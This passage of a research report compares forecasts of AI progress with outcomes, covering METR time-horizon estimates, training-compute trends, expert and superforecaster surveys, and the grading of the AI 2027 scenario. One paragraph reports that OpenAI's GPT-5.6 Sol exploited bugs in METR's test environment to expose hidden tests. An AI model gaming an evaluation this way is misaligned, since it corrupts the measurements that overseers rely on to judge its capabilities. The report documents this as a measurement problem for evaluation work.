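Other reasonable choices change the estimated horizon further. METR's post reports several for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours after the correction. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Changing the data so that the model passes every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers it to nine hours, even though the model's record is then strictly better. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed the 50% point toward longer tasks. METR finds that most reasonable alternatives lower recent 50%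 horizons and raise 80% ones, usually by less than the width of its intervals.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler needs more of METR's data to test this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's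 horizon of about four minutes falls in that range, so the shape of the early trend may be less certain than it looks.

METR warns that its measurements of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time are unreliable above 16 hours. To measure this length, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, but only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR had no human timings for 26 of those 31 tasks and used estimates, which are often wrong by a factor of two or more according to its own analysis. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the measurement depends on a few results and the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

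It added this warning on 8 May 2026, the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. If the model's 50% horizon were five times as long, as was typical in 2025, it would be about 15 hours. If it were roughly ten times as long, as with Opus 4.6, it would be about 30 hours, the length of the longest task. These estimates differ by one doubling, which over a few months is enough to determine whether the doubling time stayed within 107 to 161 days or was shorter.

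*The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out such models. This avoids the unreliable values, but it also removes models from the trend because their scores are high, which makes growth look slower than it was.

### The 2026 panel and what came after

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring 2026 survey on 20 April, the record for the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Within three weeks, Mythos Preview exceeded the public's median and came within 18 minutes of the experts'. This is not strictly a miss, because a median has no range to fall outside and more than seven months of the year remained.

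The medians imply that the panel expected task length to double about every seven months, growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months. That is almost exactly the old long-run rate. Doubling every four months would have led to about 6.4 hours. Either the panelists hadn't taken in the faster recent trend, or they expected it to slow.

Their longer-term forecast implied even slower growth. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, while the superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings above Mythos Preview's 80% horizon. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would do so in early 2027.

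Similarly, in mid-January the AI blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast the 50% horizon for 2026, and by early March the figure "already seemed clearly too conservative".

METR has found it hard to extend the series since May. METR (2026) began a time-horizon evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, for example to expose hidden tests, and METR detected this more often than for any other public model it had run in the same setup. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

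METR published a new version of the plot on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review report. Models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

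Some evidence suggests that growth has sped up again. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of Anthropic's internal data, which estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on its benchmark index since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If growth in horizons had sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would have fallen from four months to about two. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the public report.

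The measure may also be the wrong input for a model that forecasts when AI will automate research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are too tidy, and that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of the METR trend predict. A modeler who accepts this would require a longer horizon on METR's tasks before counting a system as an automated coder, which would delay the forecast date even if METR's doubling time were exactly right.

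## Forecasts and trends that came in slower than stated

Other forecasts overestimated the pace or effects of AI progress, including OpenAI's 2018 estimate of how fast training computation was growing, expert forecasts of how much AI tools help programmers, and the AI 2027 scenario. Almost none of these forecasters gave a range, so most of the errors are departures from a central value or a fitted line rather than outcomes outside a stated range.

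### The 3.4-month doubling

*AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, computation grew 300,000-fold. OpenAI aimed to estimate each run's computation to within a factor of two or three and drew a best-fit line through the estimates, but gave no range for the slope and no dated forecast. OpenAI wrote that the trend might last several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term.

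According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times from 2015 to 2018 but less than once in the following three years. Staying on the earlier trend in 2021 would have required a run costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, the same range that an XPT team used.

The count depends on rough estimates. The 2021 note put AlphaStar at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier calculation had put it at 2.4 × 10^24, which would have kept the trend roughly on course. That calculation seems to have been based on the assumption that DeepMind trained each of 600 versions for the full 14 days. A reader then found that the note's figure was more than three times too high.

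Researchers later refitted OpenAI's computation trend with more systems. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months for 2012 to 2017, so OpenAI had described its own period fairly well. They found 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 6.8, for all 93 systems from 2012 to early 2022. The 62 systems after 2017 alone give 4.5 months, so growth over the whole decade looks slower than in either part. This is because the early period ends with unusually large systems. AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much computation as any earlier system, AlphaGo Zero doubled that, and the systems that followed started from a lower level. Without the largest systems, the early years also give 4.5 months.

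OpenAI gave a single number, which did not show how uncertain the slope was with only six years of data. A range would have helped, since the refit's interval for the early years, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes the later figure of 5.7.

The early pace couldn't last because it became too expensive. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most results used one to eight graphics processors, and by 2016 the large ones used ten to a hundred. Moving from a few chips to hundreds is cheap, but after that, each doubling costs nearly twice as much as the last. Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) warned in a guest post for AI Impacts that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

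If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached about 3 × 10^31 FLOP by mid-2025. The largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, nearly 70,000 times less. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. At the same price per FLOP, a run on the old trend would have cost about $34 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States.

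A forecasting model that used this input would also have been badly wrong. A doubling time of 3.4 months adds 1.06 orders of magnitude a year, and one of 5.7 months adds 0.63. Closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes a little over nine years at the first rate and almost sixteen at the second.

### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT model on roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). That was achievable, since it is only twice the computation used for Grok 4. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less computation than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier.

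*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) traces the decrease to a change in how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in post-training, developers adjust it for particular uses. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. They then found ways to train reasoning models that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. A model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could then cost $22 million in total.

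OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have required more post-training data than it had and more experiments, which take more time and computing on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

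The slowdown went beyond one company. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models were trained with less than three times its computation. Fivefold growth a year, the trend Epoch AI measured, would have meant about 56 times as much. But that trend tracks the models trained with the most computation, which were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training computation and did not clearly outperform its rivals.

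Whether this counts as a miss depends on the forecast. One smaller model does not contradict Epoch AI's trend, because its 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year is for the average since 2020. In November 2026 Epoch AI still put that average at fivefold. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had completed a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but it described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

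Most of the 2025 slowdown came from a shift of computing to other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and was on course to spend about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-4.5's final training run, at an estimated $400 million, would be 8% of the 2024 figure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments.

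Chip supply may matter more from here on. The computing capacity that buyers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. A company whose largest run starts at 8% of new capacity could continue at that rate for between three and four years before the run needed all of it.

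Epoch AI expected growth to resume because post-training computation, which by one estimate was growing tenfold every four months, would soon rival pretraining computation. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5, but warned that the supply of good training data and practice problems might hold developers back.

The slowdown in physical computation matters less than it seems to for a model based on effective compute, which is the product of physical computation and algorithmic efficiency. A method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the pretraining compute counts as a gain in efficiency. A forecaster who checked only physical computation would see slow growth in 2025, even though effective compute kept growing.

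### Milestones whose dates passed

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave even odds that a program could beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2019, and that a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker by about 2022. Human players were still winning the annual Angry Birds contest in 2019. When Grace and colleagues asked about laundry again in 2023, respondents treated it as likely to become feasible within the next ten years.

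Neither case is firm evidence of a bad forecast. The survey is about what a leading laboratory could build if it tried, and none has made a serious effort at Angry Birds. AI Impacts also repeats its questions about every 2016 task whether or not AI has achieved it, so a later date in a later survey doesn't prove that the task was still out of reach. The forecasts gave only even odds of success by each date, so missing two would be unremarkable. Both tasks depend on handling physical objects or predicting how they will move, and the language models that wrote good essays years before the survey's forecast date helped little with either task.

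The forecast year for a 10% chance of full automation of occupations also moved later, from 2036 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2023 survey, although the year for a 50% chance moved 22 years earlier.

Individuals have made much bolder forecasts than the surveys, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades some of them. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by then, which the grader calls mostly false. McLau's forecast is easier to judge because he stated a probability, but even well-calibrated 60% forecasts fail four times in ten.

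#### The Metaculus date

In 2025, the Metaculus community's median date for the first "weakly general" AI was 2027. Futures of Intelligence (2026) reports that the date had moved to February 2028 by February 2026, and Metaculus's own list showed August 2028 in July 2026. The forecast hasn't failed, since even the 2027 date had not passed by then. The forecast wait stayed at about two years, so each year without the event pushed the date back by about a year.

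The strict resolution rule probably explains much of this. The question requires a single system that passes a demanding Turing test, interprets ambiguous pronouns in test sentences, does well on SAT mathematics from images of the exam, and learns to explore the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. The system must also have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. A developer that trains on most public text can hardly meet the limit on SAT exams, however good its model is at mathematics. It also has little commercial reason to teach the model Montezuma's Revenge.

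The community's other main forecast supports this reading. Its date for "general AI", a harder question with different tests, moved earlier between February and July 2026, from July 2033 to October 2032. If the forecasters had simply become more pessimistic about AI progress, both dates should have moved later.

### Developers who worked more slowly

METR published a randomized trial of AI coding tools in July 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they already knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast that the tools would cut the time per task by nearly 40%, giving central values without ranges. Instead, the time rose by 19%. Tasks took 1.19 times as long as without AI, about twice the 0.6 times that the experts expected.

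The developers were also wrong. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

Test scores were a poor guide to this kind of work. Most coding benchmarks use self-contained, automatically checked problems, and the model starts with as much knowledge of the code as anyone else. The developers in the trial had years of experience with large projects, whose standards no automatic test fully covers. When they used AI, they also had to explain the task, wait for the output, read it and often correct it. These differences plausibly explain why the scores were a poor guide, but the trial covered few people and one kind of work, with tools from early 2025.

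METR's 2026 follow-up found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to be useful to them were less likely to take part. But even the upper figure is well below the speedup of about 1.6 times that the experts had forecast for older tools.

Surveys give much higher numbers. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speedup of 2 times in one survey and a geometric mean of 4 times in April 2026. These reports probably overstate the gain, since the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping, but nobody knows by how much. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of AI 2027, settled on a median of 2 times for coding in mid-2026 and treated METR's 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

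### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

The AI Futures Project's scenario forecasts the same kind of speedup, along with revenues, test scores and computing. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It calculates how fast each quantity progressed relative to the scenario, and finds that the overall pace was about 65% of the predicted one.

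| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | pace of 1 | 1.04 |

The time-horizon figure uses a corrected trajectory. The group's original published graph contained an error, and against that graph the pace was only 0.66.

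The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gave higher figures because seven of the predictions were about computing, which was mostly on pace. The group prefers the category average because it thinks computing is a weaker indicator than capability of how fast AI is progressing. That is reasonable, but it reflects a split in which the inputs came in nearly as forecast while the effects came in more slowly.

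The lowest score, 17%, was for the speedup of AI research. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project wrote that before METR's trial appeared, and has since acknowledged in a reply that its estimate for early 2025 was too high. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year. Measured against the original estimates, there was almost no progress in 2025, even if AI's usefulness grew at the forecast rate from a lower start. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts makes this point and attributes the low score mostly to the group changing its mind about the level of the speedup.

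In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as its working figure. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the group also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had done badly. The group said its biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The Chinese national push for AI that the scenario places in mid-2026 had not happened either.

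All of these grades come from the scenario's writers. They also measure progress against a single path, since AI 2027 has no ranges around its numbers. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the writers, explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, whereas a pace of 1 would produce one in March 2027. Progress at 65% to 75% of the scenario's speed is therefore slower than Kokotajlo's original forecast but faster than Lifland's.

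### How the slow errors compare with the fast ones

The best comparison comes from a survey in which the same people forecast many quantities for one date, the end of 2025. Fixing the date removes the bias toward early arrivals. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half of them predicted HLMI by 2030, so they could be expected to overestimate progress.

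| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | too slow |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | too slow |
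| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | too fast |

The participants overestimated public concern by a factor of three and underestimated revenue by a factor of almost two. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also assumed two- to threefold growth a year, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

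A revenue forecast can also look too high and then look more accurate a few months later. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. In spring 2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found revenue well behind that, with OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 billion to $20 billion. By August, Reuters was reporting more than $65 billion for Anthropic alone, above the $55 billion that AI 2027 gives the leading company for 2026.

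Forecasts and trends that overestimated progress mostly missed by less than those that underestimated it. The experts were wrong by a factor of two about developers' time, and AI 2027 ran ahead of actual progress by a third or less on its writers' latest grading. By contrast, the XPT superforecasters' median for the largest training run was 11 times too low. The exception is the 2018 computation trend, on which computation would have grown about 11.5-fold a year. It actually grew less than threefold a year, and over nearly eight years the fourfold yearly error compounded to a factor of tens of thousands.

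The superforecasters gave 90% ranges for spending and chip prices, and the estimated cost of GPT-4.5 was far above the upper limit for spending. Among the forecasts that erred toward fast progress, Epoch AI's 2022 forecast of when high-quality text would run out is the clearest case of a stated range that ended too soon. The others were trend lines, medians or scenarios without stated ranges, so we can't tell how surprising their errors should have been.

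Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated the inputs to AI models. Spending, computation per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and the stock of text all exceeded at least one prominent forecast. The main overestimates were the 2018 trend and Cotra's $1 billion run, both of which came from extending a steep recent rise. By contrast, forecasters have more often overestimated AI's effects, including those on programmers' productivity, the speed of AI research and public concern. Revenue is the large exception and the best measured of these effects. The evidence on productivity comes mainly from two METR experiments and some staff surveys, whose results differ from the experiments' by a factor of three or more.

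## Why the values left their ranges

Most of the misses have more than one cause, and each of the common explanations fits only some of them. The table gives the cause that accounts for most of each error.

| Input or forecast | Forecast was | Size of the miss | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 (XPT superforecasters) | too low | 11 times; 3.1 to 5.8 standard deviations | expected growth to fade |
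| Yearly growth in spending (Direct Approach, first range) | too low | 1.6 standard deviations | early outliers flattened the trend |
| Computation per dollar, 2024 (XPT superforecasters) | too low | 2 to 6 times; up to 3.9 standard deviations | outdated baseline |
| Computation per dollar, 2025 (Cotra) | too low | 7 times; no range | old chip, small customer's price |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Cotra) | too slow | 1.3 times a year against 1.5 to 3; no range | one study of a narrow task |
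| Stock of high-quality text (Epoch AI, 2022) | too low | 5 times; 4 standard deviations | later change of definition |
| Date of HLMI (2022 survey against 2023 survey) | later | 13 years; outside the interval for the average, inside the curve | range for an average |
| MATH score, June 2022 (Hypermind) | too low | 12.7% against 50.3%; above the 90% range | hardly any earlier results |
| AI revenue, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | too low | 1.9 times; no range | success drew in money |
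| Training computation (OpenAI's 2018 trend) | too high | nearly 70,000 times by mid-2025; no range | six years of data with a one-time gain |
| Developers' time with AI tools (experts) | too optimistic | 2 times; no range | tests unlike the real work, probably |

### Weak evidence

Forecasters often had data on something close to the input and used it instead. The clearest case is Cotra's price of computation, which was a small customer's rental price, not what the best-funded developer would pay. This doesn't explain the miss on the cost of the largest run. The tournament asked for the dollar cost of computing for one experiment, and forecasters had estimates of exactly that quantity, but their range still missed by more than any other range for an outcome.

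Recognizing that a measure is an imperfect proxy doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. Cotra saw that image classification differed from training a transformative system and lowered her estimated rate of progress to allow for this, but even her starting estimate turned out to be too low.

Her estimate for algorithms also relied on six networks from one study, and the MATH forecasts of 2021 had even less evidence to support them. A reader commenting on Steinhardt (2022), *AI forecasting one year in*, recalled that the only results at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The reader argued that with so few attempts, even a score of 80% should have been given more than a 5% chance. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

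Thin evidence justifies a wide range, but it doesn't bias the central value up or down. Cotra had also done little research on chip prices, yet her 2.5-year halving time agrees with most later measurements.

Outdated starting points hurt the chip price forecasts most, because many XPT participants took their prices from an old version of a Wikipedia article. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, describes a similar lapse in the summer of 2022. Hypermind's median forecast for the best MMLU score in June 2023 was 72.5%, although he estimated that combining two published methods would already have given 74.2%.

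A forecast can be too high even when it starts from an outdated, low baseline. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that some participants seemed to start from 55% on SWE-bench Verified, when OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 71.7%. The survey had been several weeks late in updating its reference figures, but the median forecast was still too high.

An error in the starting value changes a forecast by a fixed factor, while an error in the growth rate compounds. The survey's median revenue forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the $4.7 billion that participants saw. Both the starting figure and the growth rate were too low by a factor of 1.4, so the two errors mattered equally over one year, but the error in the growth rate would have mattered far more over ten.

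### Growth that was expected to fade

Many XPT forecasters expected fast growth to slow. One team wrote that rates like the 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over seven years are hard to sustain and usually revert to the mean. According to Hadshar, participants who extended current growth on this question forecast above the median, and those at or below the median assumed a slowdown. The median spending forecast reflected the same assumption, which is the best explanation for its miss.

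But the same assumption would have improved other forecasts. Growth in training computation slowed after OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run for 2025 appears too high because she expected steep growth to continue.

If forecasters lose accuracy by expecting trends to fade, simply extending the trend should beat their forecasts. In the XPT, individual participants did not beat a simple trend extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a similar result from a long-term study, in which experts predicted political outcomes worse than crude statistical extrapolation did.

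For AI, this is weaker support than it first appears. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with a rule that predicts no change, which is the most extreme form of the assumption under test because it assumes growth stops at once. Individuals couldn't beat that rule either. The group's median may have, but the evidence is weak.

The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that participants also made the opposite error outside AI, overestimating progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' forecast of $4.50. People who generally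 expect growth to fade would probably not overestimate a new technology by a factor of 32. Participants may have relied on developers' plans for climate technology and on recent history for AI, but the institute's summary includes no test of this.

How well a plain trend would have done depends on the input.

- **Chip prices:** A trend would have worked, since the price has kept halving about every 2.5 years or faster. With current data, even the no-change rule would have beaten participants who forecast prices worse than those already available.
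- **Algorithmic efficiency:** A trend would have been closer but still too slow for language models. One team calculated that the 44-fold gain over AlexNet would become 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. That is 1.7 times a year, just above the superforecasters' range and just below the slow end of the later interval for language models.
- **Training text:** The 2022 study's trend in dataset size, at the fast end of its range, reaches about 30 trillion words by mid-2026. The largest disclosed dataset has about 32 trillion, including repeats.
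- **Spending:** A trend would have missed by less. Cottier's general trend gives $60 million at the start of 2025. If the superforecasters had centered their range there and kept its width, $400 million would still have been 2.4 to 4.5 standard deviations too high.

Extending past trends in measured capability would also have given forecasts that were too low. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

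"Extend the trend" also gives different forecasts depending on which trend is extended. A forecaster in 2022 could have extended the slow growth in record costs since 2017, Cottier's trend since 2009 or OpenAI's trend from 2012 to 2018. For the end of 2024, these give about $5 million, $60 million and, by one XPT team's estimate, $200 billion, respectively. The actual figure was about $400 million.

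### Money that raised several inputs at once

The AI boom brought in money faster than forecasters assumed. Revenue is the best example. AI Digest participants typically assumed it would grow two- to threefold, and it grew 4.8-fold. If the boom also explains the other misses, several inputs should have risen above their past trends together, but this happened only in part. The cost of the record training run has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4, which is much faster than in the five years before Minerva but slower than the longer-run growth of 2.6 to 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI has measured.

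Chip prices don't fit the explanation at all. During the rush for chips from early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year, possibly because sellers could charge more when buyers were competing. Algorithmic progress also fits poorly, since much of the measured gain came before the boom.

Errors in the same direction distort a forecast far more than errors that partly cancel. If a forecast multiplies four inputs and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If all four errors point the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of sixteen.

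Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a comparison by John Crox, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the length of training runs. Both modelers left this input out, which in effect fixed it at a constant with no range.

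### Ranges that were narrow or changed meaning

The 2023 survey date for HLMI is outside the earlier interval only because that interval described the average opinion. This explanation does not apply to the XPT spending forecasts, which came from participants' own 5th and 95th percentiles for the outcome.

Some ranges for outcomes were too narrow because the forecasting interface limited their width. Eli Lifland, who took part in the Hypermind contest, thought there was about a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range without that limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile, so the interface probably doesn't explain that miss.

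Ordinary overconfidence also played a part. In 2022, Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts gave almost the same median forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 (80.7% and 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributes the difference mainly to his practice at calibration, because most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

A later change of definition can make a forecast miss or leave it without an answer. Epoch AI's 2022 dates for running out of high-quality text failed mainly because developers began to use text that the study had not counted. AI Digest participants gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of persuasion risk from medium to high in 2025, but OpenAI removed the category in April. Redefinition doesn't explain the change in the expert surveys. AI Impacts has kept its HLMI question almost unchanged since 2016, and the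 forecast date still moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the fourth.

### Whether forecasters shaded their inputs

Forecasters may also have adjusted their inputs until the date sounded reasonable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less decided Bio Anchors' conclusion in advance. The commenter argued that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The commenter was describing ordinary motivated thinking and did not accuse her of deceit.

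The commenter's evidence was that Cotra later moved her date in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than events. The commenter granted that she moved it before the largest shift in opinion, which came with ChatGPT.

Scott Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice, because she had only one study of this kind and her other inputs were roughly right. He added that rounding the rate up instead of down would still have left her date far too late. The arithmetic supports this. If she had used her source's unadjusted figure of 16 months instead of 30, expected growth in effective compute would have risen from 3.6 to about 4.6 times a year, still less than half the actual rate.

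The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date in 2020. That shows she had room to choose, but not that she chose a version for its conclusion. Her forecast of a $1 billion run also counts somewhat against shading, since it was much bolder than most forecasts. Someone who believes in shading could reply that the high spending figure offset the slow algorithmic progress, and the commenter admitted that the shading hypothesis is hard to falsify.

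The XPT comes closer to a test, because its participants forecast several inputs without calculating a date from them. Epoch AI released the Direct Approach about seven months after the tournament closed. Hadshar found that the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, while the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. The experts' figures were 65% and 16%. If participants had bent their inputs to match their conclusions, each group's two figures should have been much closer.

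The gap is inconclusive, because Hadshar thinks the participants would probably have rejected the model's other assumptions. But the participants forecast slower growth in spending and efficiency than Epoch AI did, so low inputs can arise even when nobody is adjusting a model to give an acceptable date.

People may still prefer unremarkable numbers when they answer each question separately. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Expecting HLMI early may have influenced their forecasts, or their view of the trends may have led them to expect it early. Participants who expected HLMI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late.

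### Whether the cases are selected

Failed forecasts attract more attention than successful ones, so a list of misses is poor evidence of how often forecasters are wrong. Selection can also distort the apparent direction of the errors. Someone who read only the bold claims in *2025 in AI predictions*, such as a programmer's offer to bet heavily that his own project would reach AGI by the end of the year, would think forecasters usually expect too much progress.

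Scoring a complete list avoids the problem. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 narrow milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. He estimated that respondents had expected about 9 of them to happen by February 2023, and judged that 10 had, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. In his table, eight milestones had reached the date by which respondents gave them even odds of happening, and four of them had happened.

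He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if every forecast wait had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if every wait had been two-thirds as long. So on this list, their forecasts were not generally too early or too late. However, text generation and coding advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

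A score of 0.21 is only modestly better than 0.25, although Levermore rounded probabilities down, which counted against the respondents. He also graded the list before GPT-4 was released. The survey gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031 and a 90% chance by 2071, so DeepSeek's 2025 result came before the respondents' 80% range began.

Some other forecasts were also accurate. Two of Hypermind's four results for 2022 fell inside their ranges, as did its MATH result for 2023. Cottier's range for the largest run of 2025 contained the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, and the middle half of the Metaculus community's forecast contained the first cost that resolved. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI judged the median forecast right or fairly close on four of five benchmarks. Participants also gave probabilities of 60% and 65% to two increases in OpenAI's risk ratings that later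 happened, but only 30% to a third that also happened.

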